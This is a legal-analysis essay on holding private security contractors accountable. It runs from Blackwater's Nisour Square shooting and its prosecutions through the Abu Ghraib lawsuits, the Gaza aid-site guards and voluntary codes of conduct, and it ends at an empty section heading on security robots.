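The federal appeals court in Washington set out the events in *United States of America v. Nicholas Abram Slatten* (2017). A car bomb exploded near a diplomat whom Blackwater was protecting under a State Department contract. One Blackwater team went to evacuate the diplomat. A second team, Raven 23, had orders to meet the first team at a checkpoint and provide support. Raven 23's leader, Jimmy Watson, ignored those orders and took his four armoured vehicles to Nisour Square, which he meant to "lock down".

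The convoy stopped at the south end, and the guards and Iraqi police halted the traffic. Two or three minutes later, witnesses heard shots. A bullet hit Ahmed Al-Rubia'y, the driver of a white Kia, in the forehead. Days earlier, a Blackwater analyst had flagged this type of car as a possible car bomb.

Two Iraqi police officers went to the Kia and waved at the convoy to stop firing. The car in front then moved off and the Kia rolled forward. The guards fired heavily at it and launched grenades, which set it alight. They killed the passenger, Al-Rubia'y's mother. They then shot at people further south who were hiding or running away. One member of the team described an unarmed man behind a car who seemed to be working out which way was safe, and who fell when he ran. Later, while the team was hitching up a disabled vehicle, another member saw one of the guards shoot an Iraqi who had his hands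 up. There was more shooting to the west and north as the convoy left.

The shooting did very little to protect the client, since the diplomat was elsewhere and Raven 23 was not supposed to be in the square. The guards were still allowed to defend themselves and each other. Their lawyers said that the Kia had pulled out of the stopped traffic and driven at the convoy, and that the team had come under fire. If a guard reasonably believed the car was a bomb, the ordinary tests for deadly force might excuse the shots at its driver.

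But one of the police officers testified that the Kia began to roll only after its driver was dead. Two witnesses thought they had heard an AK-47, yet the trial judge noted that nobody reported seeing an insurgent's weapon. Even if the defence was right about the Kia, that would not explain why guards shot people who were running away from the convoy. Far more of the team held their fire than used their weapons, so most of them apparently saw no need to shoot.

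### Order 17 and the Iraqi courts

A country normally tries killings that happen on its own territory. The Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body that governed Iraq after the 2003 invasion, had largely prevented this there. Three days before its rule was due to end, the Coalition Provisional Authority (2004) issued a revised Order 17, which made foreign contractors immune from "Iraqi legal process" for acts they performed under their contracts. The term covered arrest, detention, and criminal, civil and administrative proceedings.

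This immunity was narrower than the one for soldiers, which was not tied to a contract. Contractors also had to respect Iraqi law. A prosecutor in Baghdad could have argued that shooting a man with his hands up is not part of any contract to protect diplomats, and that the guard who did it therefore had no immunity.

If a contractor's "sending state", here the United States, certified that he had acted within his contract, an Iraqi court had to treat the certificate as conclusive. Only the sending state could waive the contractor's immunity, and it had to do so in writing. The government that had hired the guards could therefore decide whether an Iraqi court could try them. In Denver, 9News had no comparable power to certify that Matthew Dolloff had been doing his job properly when he shot Lee Keltner.

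There were reasons to give contractors some protection. Governments that send forces abroad customarily agree on special rules about local courts, and Iraq in 2004 was still rebuilding its institutions. Without immunity, some firms might have refused to send anyone. Order 17 also stated that the immunity was not for the benefit of the individuals it covered, and left their home countries free to prosecute them.

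Order 17 exempted contractors from Iraqi licensing rules for work under their contracts, but security companies still had to follow the rules of the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA). A separate CPA memorandum required them to register with the Ministry of Trade and put them under the Ministry of Interior. According to the memorandum, some companies were already operating without registration.

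In January 2009 an agreement between the United States and Iraq gave Iraq the primary right to try contractors working for American forces. But a trial for the killings at Nisour Square was realistic only in the United States.

### A statute written for the Defense Department

Most American criminal statutes do not apply abroad. The military used to deal with part of this problem by court-martialling civilians who accompanied its forces. The Supreme Court ended this in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) and *Kinsella v. Singleton* (1960), because courts martial did not give civilians the protections the Constitution guarantees. The host country could usually prosecute instead, but often declined if the victim was also American.

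Congress responded in 2000 with the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which lets federal courts try people who commit serious crimes abroad while employed by or accompanying the armed forces. A crime counts as serious if it would be punishable by more than a year in prison when committed on land or waters under special federal jurisdiction. The Act originally covered the Defense Department's contractors but not those of other agencies.

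The abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq exposed the problem, because some contractors there worked under the Interior Department. In 2004 Congress extended the Act to contractors of any federal agency, but only "to the extent such employment relates to supporting the mission" of the Defense Department overseas.

Blackwater's guards worked for the State Department, which has its own statutory duty to protect diplomats. Four of them, Nicholas Slatten, Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard, argued that the Act therefore did not cover them. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. The majority considered what the men's employment involved, not whether the shooting itself had helped the military. By 2007 the Defense Department was trying to rebuild Iraq as well as fight insurgents, and an Army colonel described restoring water and electricity and organising local leaders. The diplomats were working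 on the same reconstruction, and their guards made that work possible.

Blackwater had also taken over most of the diplomatic convoys that Army platoons used to escort, which freed the soldiers for other duties, and it had sent guards to help military units in firefights. On this reading, the words "to the extent" required only that the job support the military's mission at the time of the crime.

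Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented in part. She thought "to the extent" limited the kind of work the Act covered, and said that Congress could have written "if" had it wanted to cover everything a contractor did. She would have asked whether the guards were directly or indirectly supporting the Defense Department when they entered the square. She warned that the limit would have almost no effect if the Department's mission included everything that helped to build a nation.

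Brown accepted that a jury could have found that freeing soldiers for other work was enough support for the military's mission. She objected to the jury instructions, which required only that the men's employment bear "some relationship" to supporting that mission. Jurors might have relied on help that other guards had given soldiers on other days. They had also seen statements from Gordon England, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, that these guards were not supporting his department's mission. She would have given all four men a new trial.

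Brown's reading fits the words better, since "extent" is a strange way to refer to time. But it could have the odd result of making guards harder to prosecute the further they strayed from their assigned task, because it would be easier to argue that they were not supporting anyone's mission. Raven 23, for example, was in the square against orders.

The majority's reading doesn't cover every contractor either. The majority declined to say whether the Act would apply to a State Department caterer's employee who assaulted someone in Iraq. If a security firm's guard shot a motorist while protecting an American ambassador in a country where the United States has no military operation, he would have no Defense Department mission to support. If he flew home before the local police found him, American prosecutors might have nothing to charge him with.

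### Statements the prosecutors could not use

State Department investigators began interviewing the team within hours of the shooting, and the guards had to take part. One later testified that the investigators had promised not to use anything he said against him if he was truthful. Two days after the shooting, he signed a statement that contained a similar promise but allowed prosecutors to charge him if he lied.

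The department had good reason to want quick answers about what its guards had done. But the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors may not use compelled statements, or evidence derived from them, against the person who made them. A private security firm that orders a guard to explain a shooting does not usually create this problem, but Blackwater's client was the government.

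A grand jury indicted the guards in December 2008. In 2009 the trial judge dismissed the whole case because some of the grand jury's witnesses had drawn on the guards' compelled statements. The appeals court agreed in 2011 that the statements were compelled, but told the judge to determine how they had affected the evidence against each man. The government then assigned new prosecutors, who took the case to a new grand jury.

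The government dropped its original manslaughter charges against Slatten, then charged him with manslaughter again. In April 2014 the appeals court ruled that the new charge had come too late. Murder has no time limit, so prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder, for which he faced life in prison. They offered to reduce the charge to manslaughter if he gave up his defence based on the delay. Slatten argued that they were punishing him for winning in the appeals court. The judges called the issue close but allowed the murder charge because it was the only one left.

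### The convictions and the appeal

The trial took place in the summer of 2014, and the jury deliberated for seven weeks. It convicted Slatten of murdering Al-Rubia'y. It also convicted the other three of voluntary manslaughter and attempted manslaughter:

| Guard | Killings | Attempted killings |
|---|---|---|
| Slough | 13 | 17 |
| Liberty | 8 | 12 |
| Heard | 6 | 11 |

Another guard, Jeremy Ridgeway, had pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. Slatten received a life sentence. The others convicted at trial each received 30 years and one day. The 30 years were the mandatory minimum for using a machine gun or a destructive device, such as a grenade, in a violent crime, and the extra day was for all the killings and attempted killings together.

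In August 2017 the appeals court upheld nearly all the manslaughter convictions but vacated Slatten's murder conviction. Prosecutors had argued that Slatten, the team's best marksman, started the shooting because he hated Iraqis and wanted revenge for the attacks of 11 September 2001. But one of his co-defendants had told State Department investigators three times that he himself had shot the driver of the white car. Slatten could not use those statements at a joint trial because of the investigators' promise, and the trial judge had refused him a separate one.

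The appeals judges thought the jury should have heard this evidence. The co-defendant had kept to the same basic story, and he risked prosecution if he lied. Both Iraqi officers also thought the first shots had come from a gunner on top of a vehicle, while Slatten was lying inside one. The statements that had caused the first prosecution to fail also led the judges to overturn the most serious conviction in the second.

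The judges also held, two to one, that the 30-year sentences were cruel and unusual punishment. The machine-gun law was aimed mainly at criminals who choose to bring guns with them, but these guards had to carry theirs for work. The majority attributed the killings more to "panic and poor judgment" than to a plan. It reasoned that if courts make allowances for police officers' split-second decisions, they should make even more for people supporting the military in a hostile place.

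Judge Judith Rogers dissented on the sentences, and her argument is stronger than the majority's. The trial judge had set each man's sentence as a whole. He gave one day for the killings because the weapons charge already carried 30 years, and he said he was "very satisfied" with the total. Thirty years is a severe sentence for a panicked shot at a car that might be carrying a bomb, but the least culpable of the three had been convicted of killing six people. The majority was right that the choice of weapon was a poor measure of the men's guilt, since they had been issued with it. That justified moving more of the sentence to the manslaughter counts, but it did not make the total unconstitutional.

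### The retrials and the pardons

Slatten's first retrial ended without a verdict in 2018. A third jury convicted him of first-degree murder that December, and in August 2019 the judge again sentenced him to life. The following month the other three received shorter sentences: 15 years for Slough, 14 for Liberty, and 12 years and seven months for Heard.

President Donald Trump pardoned all four guards on 22 December 2020. The White House cited their military service and the appeals court's ruling that Slatten's first jury should have heard more evidence. It also said that the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. The ruling was a poor reason for a pardon, because the court had already ordered a new trial and another jury had convicted Slatten. The concern about the investigator was more serious, but much of the case rested on testimony from the guards' colleagues.

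A president can pardon only federal crimes, so he could not release the men who killed Ahmaud Arbery from their Georgia life sentences, or pardon Tyron Henton if a Texas court convicted him of murder. No state had prosecuted the Nisour Square guards, and Order 17 had kept the case out of the Iraqi courts. After the pardons, a civil suit was the only remaining way to hold anyone responsible in court.

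### Whether Congress has closed the gap

Congress has not closed the gap in the 2000 Act. Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 3267*, which includes changes made by the Congress that began in January 2025, still has the "to the extent" limit for agencies other than the Defense Department.

Legislators have had several chances to close the gap in the law on crimes by contractors abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act* (2013) described a House bill from Representative David Price that would cover federal employees and contractors more widely. At the time, the government had hundreds of thousands of civilian workers overseas. Human Rights First's *Senate Judiciary Committee Passes Bill on U.S. Civilian Contractor Accountability Abroad* reported that the committee had unanimously approved a Senate version. The group pointed out that a contractor might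 escape punishment for rape or murder under the existing law because he worked for the wrong department.

Senator Patrick Leahy again introduced a bill while the Blackwater trial was under way, the *Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2014* (Congressional Record, 2014). In a speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Senate Resolutions*, he noted that seven years after the shooting the defendants were still disputing whether an American court could try them. He introduced another version in the next Congress, but none of these bills became law.

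Causes' *Prosecuting Overseas Crimes Committed by U.S. Contractors (S. 1377)* quotes one objection, that agents should not have to pay for lawyers and risk prison "at the political whim of the Justice Department". People who do dangerous work for the government have reason to worry about officials who judge them later from Washington. But Defense Department contractors already face that risk, and the objection includes no reason to treat a State Department bodyguard differently.

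The gap would not be hard to close. A separate chapter of federal law already covers contractors of every federal agency, whether or not their work is linked to the military, as Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 3272* shows. That chapter applies only to certain crimes, chiefly human trafficking, but Congress could use the same definition of who is covered for murder and manslaughter.

The 2017 ruling makes the gap less important in a conflict like Iraq, where a court following it would probably find that most diplomatic guards support the military's mission. The ruling binds only federal courts in Washington, but prosecutors have some control over where they bring a case. When several people commit a crime abroad together, the government may try them all where it arrests any one of them. In the Blackwater case, the government arranged for Ridgeway to fly from California to Washington for his arrest,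 and the D.C. Circuit approved.

### Homestead and the Anti-Pinkerton Act

All of these laws deal with a guard after he has shot someone. An older statute, known as the Anti-Pinkerton Act, might have prevented the government from hiring Blackwater at all. It was passed after a battle at a steel mill and is named after the company that later arranged the guard in Denver.

In 1892 steelworkers went on strike at Andrew Carnegie's mill in Homestead, Pennsylvania, and the managers hired 300 armed Pinkerton men to protect it. As the men approached on river barges, they and strikers on the banks began shooting at each other, and several people died. In *United States of America Ex Rel. David P. Weinberger v. Equifax, Inc*, the federal appeals judge Gee (1977) described the Anti-Pinkerton Act as an expression of "legislative frustration". Congress wanted to stop employers from using Pinkertons as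 a private army, but thought it had no power to do so and left the matter to the states.

Congress could at least control whom the government hired. Representative O'Neill of Missouri proposed a ban that would also have covered federal contractors who employed Pinkertons or other armed guards. The Senate thought this too broad, so Congress adopted a narrower version for one year in 1892 and made it permanent in 1893. The Act, which is still in force, bars the federal government from employing anyone who works for "the Pinkerton Detective Agency, or similar organization".

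Officials once applied those words strictly. In *Individual Employed by Pinkerton Detective Agency May Not Be Employed by Government* (1976), the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that an Air Force contract for security guards broke the Act and recommended cancelling the contract.

The *Equifax* case changed this a year later. David Weinberger sued a credit-reporting company that the government paid for information on job applicants. He argued that it investigated people much as a detective agency would and was therefore "similar" to Pinkerton. Judge Gee, writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, held that the proper comparison was with Pinkerton as it was in 1892, and that a company was similar only if it offered "quasi-military armed forces for hire". Equifax supplied no armed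 guards, so the court did not need to decide how many guards, or what weapons, would make a force quasi-military.

The audit office adopted the test in 1978 without defining "quasi-military" either. It added that providing guards, even armed ones, does not make a company a quasi-military force. Federal purchasing rules repeated this under the heading *Services of quasi-military armed forces*.

In 2006 Brian Scott, who wanted to bid for Army work in Iraq, challenged two proposed contracts, arguing that they called for combat. One was for escorting cargo convoys, with at least three armed vehicles for every ten trucks. The other was for guards to staff the gates and towers of a large military base and "repel" attacks. GAO rejected his challenge in *Brian X. Scott* (2006), comparing the work to that of bank guards and armed escorts for valuable cargo. The contracts ruled out offensive operations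 and required guards to call for military help if someone attacked.

In February 2008, five months after Nisour Square, the government relied on this decision when it answered public comments on its contracting rules. It wrote in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2005-011* (2008) that security contractors are not mercenaries and that protecting people and property is not a job reserved for the government.

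On this approach the Act almost certainly did not cover Blackwater, which the State Department had hired to protect diplomats. Yet the Pinkertons at Homestead were also there to protect their client's property. If protective work can't be quasi-military, it is hard to see why Congress objected to them. O'Neill said that people objected to Pinkerton's "armed guards", not its detectives. A convoy of armoured vehicles with machine guns and grenades resembles an army at least as much as the 300 Pinkertons on barges did.

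The argument for the narrow reading is that Congress was worried about strikes, and that a ban on all armed guards would stop the government from hiring a contractor to protect an ordinary office. That is a good reason not to ban every armed guard, but it does not explain why the weapons, numbers and setting should count for so little. The audit office could have let the Army hire gate guards and still asked whether a particular convoy had become a military unit.

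Officials have since removed Pinkerton's name from the rule on quasi-military forces but kept the rule itself. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 37*, told buyers at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, to use the rewritten version from November 2025. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 37* brought in the rewritten rules for military contracts in February 2026. A clause in GSA's *Prohibition Regarding "Quasi-Military Armed Forces"* (1999) still forbids contractors to offer such forces and refers them to *Equifax* for the meaning, although that decision does not define the term.

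Even under a broader reading, the Act would have been hard to enforce. It contains no penalty, and the Fifth Circuit held that Weinberger could not sue under it directly because the government's contract had not injured him. Scott could bring a challenge as a would-be bidder, but a contract protest would have been little use to the people in Nisour Square, who had no reason to know what the State Department's contracts said before Blackwater's guards arrived.

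## Suing and regulating contractors abroad: from Abu Ghraib to Gaza

A presidential pardon does not stop victims from suing for damages. The longest American case testing whether foreigners can win such a suit against a military contractor involved interrogators, not guards. In 2008, former prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq sued CACI Premier Technology, a Virginia company that questioned detainees there for the US Army. A jury awarded three of them $42 million in November 2024. An appeals court upheld the award in March 2026 but ordered the case dismissed in August, because the US Supreme Court had ruled out the legal basis for their suit. In April the Supreme Court had allowed suits on another basis, but the three men had dropped their claims on that basis years before.

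### The interrogators at Abu Ghraib

The Army ran Abu Ghraib during the occupation of Iraq but had too few interrogators, so the contractor CACI supplied more. CACI worried that many of the people it was sending were not properly qualified, according to *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, a March 2026 decision by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. They formally reported to military officers, but the court found a "command vacuum" in which CACI's interrogators told military police how to treat prisoners. Reports of abuse reached the company's headquarters in October 2003, and it did not intervene.

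The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes Suhail Al Shimari as a school principal, Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e as a fruit vendor and Salah Al-Ejaili as a journalist. Their treatment included sexual assault, dog attacks, forced nudity and threats to their families. They alleged that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften" them up for questioning, but not that CACI's staff had physically abused them.

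The first trial, in April 2024, ended without a verdict. The second jury found that CACI had conspired to torture prisoners and to subject them to cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The jury awarded each plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

The men relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over a tort "committed in violation of the law of nations". The statute does not itself create a right to sue, or cause of action. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said that judges could occasionally create one if the international rule behind it was as definite and widely accepted as the rules familiar in 1789.

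CACI also argued that the abuse had happened in Iraq and that American statutes are presumed not to apply abroad. The Fourth Circuit answered that the United States had "complete jurisdiction and control" over the prison in late 2003, much as it does at Guantanamo Bay, because the Coalition Provisional Authority ran the country and no Iraqi government existed. It added that enough of the relevant conduct had taken place in the United States anyway. Because the same Authority gave foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi courts, a win for CACI on this point would have left people held in an American-run prison with very few places to sue.

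### What Cisco closed

The Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on 23 June 2026 ended the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs' lawsuit. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, alleged that the American technology company Cisco had built a surveillance system that helped Chinese officials find and torture them. Six justices held that courts may not create any new causes of action for violations of international law.

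Justice Barrett reasoned mainly that suits of this kind nearly always affect foreign policy, which belongs to the President and Congress, and that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress. *Sosa* had set such a strict test that the Supreme Court had never found a claim that met it. She concluded that the class of permissible new claims was "a null set".

Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. Barrett answered the charge of unsettling the law by arguing that nobody plans around the remote chance that an American court will create a claim for them if they are injured. That argument is fair enough for future victims, but much less fair to three men who had spent 18 years litigating under a test the Supreme Court had written and had already persuaded a jury.

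Barrett left in place the offences that the jurist William Blackstone listed in 1769: piracy, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and violating a safe conduct (a state's promise of safe passage). A foreign ambassador beaten up by a private guard in Washington can therefore probably still sue under the statute, but the civilians shot in Nisour Square could not.

CACI (2026) told the Fourth Circuit that this settled the matter. The plaintiffs replied that their claims corresponded to piracy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) sets out their argument that CACI, like pirates, had pursued profit, acted cruelly, lacked a sovereign's authorisation and operated where no foreign sovereign had jurisdiction. The judges had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March.

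On 28 August the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment in a short opinion that did not discuss the comparison to piracy. Judge Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, addressed it separately. He wrote that piracy is robbery at sea and that this case involved neither robbery nor the sea. He also thought that if the comparison worked, any modern human rights violation would qualify, which would again allow claims that *Cisco* had ruled out. His reasoning is hard to dispute, but Barrett did preserve claims for torts "corresponding to" Blackstone's three, which could be read to cover slightly more than those three. On 30 November the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026).

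Congress did create one cause of action, in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, but it is of little use against a firm like CACI. The Act covers torturers who act under the authority of a foreign nation, and the Supreme Court held in 2012 that only human beings, not companies, can be liable under it. Under *Cisco*, the Act also does not reach people who merely help a torturer, although someone who orders torture may still be liable.

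That leaves ordinary tort law, such as the law of assault and false imprisonment that applies to a store detective. The Falun Gong plaintiffs are now trying to use it, arguing that the Alien Tort Statute still lets federal courts hear state-law claims when the tort also violates international law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author joined a brief on their side, points out that the statute's wording supports them. Cisco replies that the Constitution does not let federal courts take such cases. If Cisco is right, the plaintiffs may have to start again in a state court.

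### Tort law on the battlefield

The bigger obstacle to state-law claims by victims of contractors in a war has been another decision about Abu Ghraib, the D.C. Circuit's *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009). Other Iraqis had sued CACI and Titan, which supplied interpreters. The trial judge dismissed the claims against Titan because its interpreters were "soldiers in all but name". He let the claims against CACI continue because its interrogators also answered to their company, whose site manager said he could forbid interrogations that broke its ethics policy.

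The appeals court protected both firms, by two votes to one. It started from the rule that nobody can sue the US government over the combatant activities of its forces in wartime. The statute containing that exception does not cover contractors, but in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court had borrowed a different exception from the same statute to protect a manufacturer. A Marine pilot had drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards, as the government had specified.

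Judge Silberman thought the exception for combat had a wider purpose, "the elimination of tort from the battlefield". He reasoned that war requires people to take risks, and that a commander should not have to wonder whether a jury will later call those risks unreasonable. He thought this applied equally to contractors under military command. He added that lawsuits would pull soldiers into court, where the firm and the Army would blame each other, and that the firm would pass its costs on to taxpayers.

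Courts martial had convicted several soldiers over Abu Ghraib, but prosecutors charged none of the contractors' employees and the government did not seek any remedy under the contracts. Silberman accepted that the employees were not subject to normal military discipline, but the firms still had the Army's protection from lawsuits.

Victims could ask the Army for compensation, and the lead plaintiff, Haidar Saleh, received $5,000, although the Army's investigation indicated that nobody had interrogated or abused him. Some victims received more by settling with a contractor. In 2013, a contractor other than CACI agreed to pay $5.28 million to 71 former inmates, according to Arab News' *Judge rejects military contractor's effort to toss out Abu Ghraib torture lawsuit*, an average of about $74,000 each.

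The Fourth Circuit later adopted the rule from *Saleh* and applied it to a claim by an American soldier. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up as he walked towards a Veterans Day race. He killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

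The military knew Nayeb had once been involved with the Taliban and approved him anyway, under a policy of hiring Afghans. But Fluor was supposed to keep him in "constant view" whenever he left his work site. Instead, he walked around the base alone for nearly an hour, carrying a bomb he had built there with tools he did not need for his job. The Army's investigators held Fluor primarily responsible. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law, and the lower courts threw the case out because it arose from combat.

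The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) revived the claim against Fluor in April, by six votes to three. Justice Thomas found nothing in the Constitution or any statute that barred the claim. He read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government told it to do exactly what the plaintiff complains about. In an example the opinion borrows from *Boyle*, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, so the manufacturer can meet the order and still add a safety feature that state law requires. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to let one of them walk off unsupervised.

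*Hencely* did not formally overrule *Saleh*, which came from another appeals court, but it left little support for the idea that war alone bars a claim. Thomas repeatedly quoted Judge Garland's dissent in *Saleh*. Justice Kavanaugh, who had been in the *Saleh* majority as an appeals judge, again sided with the contractor, this time in dissent.

Suppose a guard on a military convoy shoots a motorist. The guard's firm probably still has a defence if an officer had validly ordered the guards to fire at any car that passed a certain marker, but probably not if the guard ignored the rules on force in his contract. Blackwater's team at Nisour Square would have been difficult to defend on this basis because it was in the square against orders.

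Justice Alito's dissent makes the strongest case for keeping such claims out of court. Fluor had said it would blame the military for the bombing, so its lawyers might question commanders about why they let a former Taliban member onto the base. A jury could end up judging a wartime policy, possibly under Afghan law. The problem would be worse in a case like Abu Ghraib, because the more abuse officers had approved, the stronger the firm's defence would look. But dismissing every claim would protect a firm that had disobeyed the Army as fully as one that had followed its orders, and it is hard to see how that would help the war effort. Thomas noted that the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's immunity to cover their own actions.

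Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices. Taxpayers will presumably pay part of any increase. Higher prices would at least include some of the cost of the harm careless firms do, which the people they injure would otherwise bear.

All this came too late for the men in *Al Shimari*. They had also brought claims under state law at first, but later dropped them. The August order dismissed their case without prejudice, so it does not itself prevent a new suit on another basis, but the time limit for suing over events in 2003 might.

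### The aid sites in Gaza

The armed Americans who guarded food distribution sites in Gaza in 2025 did so for a client called the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, not for the US military. Israel and the United States backed the foundation, a non-profit incorporated in Delaware in November 2024, as an alternative to the UN's aid system. The foundation used a logistics company, Safe Reach Solutions, which contracted UG Solutions of North Carolina to supply the guards. A similar chain of contracts placed an unlicensed bodyguard with a television producer in Denver.

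In *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025), two UG Solutions contractors anonymously told the Associated Press that colleagues fired live ammunition and threw stun grenades as hungry people scrambled for food. They also said that many of the guards were unqualified and unvetted. According to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, guards used bullets, stun grenades and pepper spray at nearly every distribution, even when there was no threat. At a single distribution in June, according to internal messages, they used 37 stun grenades, 27 rubber-and-smoke projectiles and 60 cans of pepper spray.

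The companies disputed this account. Safe Reach Solutions said there had been no serious injuries at any of its sites, JNS reported. The foundation said its security "has not used any lethal force in any matter", as quoted by Czerny (2025) in *International Rights Groups Readying Legal Cases Against the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation*. UG Solutions said in NDTV's *Inside An American Mercenary Group Accused Of War Crimes In Gaza* that its staff relied mainly on bullhorns, sound grenades and pepper spray.

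The accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a guard's employer may not count live rounds fired over people's heads as lethal force. The Associated Press's videos and witnesses support the description of chaos, but they are weaker evidence of whether a guard's bullet hit anyone.

Many people died near the sites, and most of the published accusations about those deaths concern Israeli soldiers. The Center for Constitutional Rights counted at least 1,400 Palestinians killed while seeking aid between late May and 20 August 2025. Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, reported that Israeli troops around the sites had opened fire and killed hundreds. The Israeli military says its soldiers fired to deal with threats and control crowds. Someone suing UG Solutions over a death would have to prove either that its guards, rather than the soldiers nearby, caused it or that the firm was legally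 responsible for drawing people into the soldiers' line of fire.

The International Commission of Jurists (2025) published a letter in June warning the foundation and both companies that they risked criminal and civil liability if they carried on. In August the Center for Constitutional Rights (2025) asked Delaware's attorney general to investigate the foundation and seek to revoke its charter. The center also sued the Trump administration to obtain records about $30 million of American funding. None of these steps could compensate anyone hurt at a site. Revoking the charter would have ended the foundation's legal existence but left the security firms free to work for someone else.

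A damages claim against the firms would now depend heavily on state law, because *Cisco* rules out suing them for war crimes under the Alien Tort Statute. *Hencely* makes a wartime defence harder, and that defence was never well suited to guards whose client was a private foundation. A court would still have to decide which country's tort law applied. Prosecutors would have difficulty using the statute applied to Blackwater's guards, because it covers people working for or with the US government. Federal laws on torture and war crimes apply regardless of the employer, but they require proof of conduct much worse than careless crowd control.

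The foundation's sites closed after the October 2025 ceasefire. By early 2026, according to the same Reuters story, UG Solutions was recruiting Arabic speakers with combat experience and discussing a new role with the Board of Peace, the body President Trump set up to oversee Gaza.

In *New Humanitarian Actors* (2026), Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic describes the foundation as part of a wider trend that includes the work in Haiti of Vectus Global, a company run by Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince. The clinic argues that these groups work outside the UN's coordination system and without apparent regard for humanitarian principles, and that in some cases they have contributed to serious abuses.

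### The Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct

Governments and companies have agreed on standards for this kind of work, but courts cannot directly enforce most of them. The Montreux Document came out of talks led by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Seventeen states, including the United States, Britain, Iraq and China, endorsed it in September 2008, a year after Nisour Square.

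Its first part restates law that already binds states. A government cannot escape its duties in war by hiring a company, and it may not hand over certain tasks, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. The second part recommends good practices. A state that hires a security firm should check the firm's past conduct and training, set rules on the use of force, and make sure prosecutors and victims can take the firm's staff to court. The second part also makes recommendations for the states where firms work and the states where they are based.

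The document creates no new legal obligations and has no tribunal. It also works best when a government is the client. In Gaza the client was a foundation, so the United States could say it had not hired the guards, even though it helped pay for the operation and the companies were based in the United States.

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (2010) is addressed to the firms themselves, and many of its rules resemble those for a shop guard in England. Guards must avoid force where they reasonably can, and may fire at people only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a grave crime that threatens life. They may hold someone who has attacked them, their client or the property they protect, but must hand him over to the authorities as soon as they can. They may question detainees only if a state has specifically hired the firm to do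 so and the staff are properly trained. CACI's contract could have met that condition, but the Code would still have prohibited the treatment of Al Shimari because it forbids torture in all circumstances.

An association in Geneva has overseen the Code since 2013. Governments, companies and civil society groups share control of its board. The association certifies and monitors member firms, receives complaints, and can suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. It cannot fine a firm, imprison a guard or order anyone to pay a victim, and it has no authority over a firm that never joined.

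Clients can give the Code more force by refusing to hire firms outside the association. A state can go further and put the requirement into law. Since 2015 Switzerland has required companies that provide security abroad from its territory to sign up to the Code, and has banned them from taking a direct part in fighting.

The industry argues first that contractors are needed. The Army hired CACI because it lacked interrogators, and aid convoys in a war zone need protection. UG Solutions describes its work as building a bridge between security and humanitarian operations. Supporters of voluntary codes add that companies can adopt one quickly, and that it still applies when a firm works in countries whose regulators are weak or absent. A good firm has a commercial reason to join if its clients care about certification, and it may accept inspections it would fight in court if a government imposed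 them.

Critics answer that the firms most likely to shoot into a crowd are the least likely to join, and that a client in a hurry may not ask whether a firm has joined. These criticisms are fair, but they count more against relying on the Code alone than against having it. An association can inspect a firm's training before it deploys, which a damages claim cannot do. It offers no remedy to the person who gets hurt, but a government could supply one by requiring membership, insurance and consent to be sued as conditions of working abroad.

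Some states want a treaty to regulate contractors. In 2010 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to consider a binding instrument, over the opposition of the United States and Britain. A new group took over in 2017 with the more cautious task of drafting an international framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", which left open whether it would be binding. In 2023 the Council extended that mandate for three years, which took the talks into the autumn of 2026 without committing states to a treaty. A treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, so its value to someone shot by a foreign guard would depend on whether the guard's home country had done so.

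## Robots and software that protect a client

Shops, casinos and armies hire guards, and the law judges what those guards decide to do. Machines now do some of this work. Robots patrol car parks and electrical substations, and software monitors a client's computer network and blocks attackers. The law on both is largely untested, and most arguments about it come from legal scholars, practising lawyers and members of Congress.

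### Security robots

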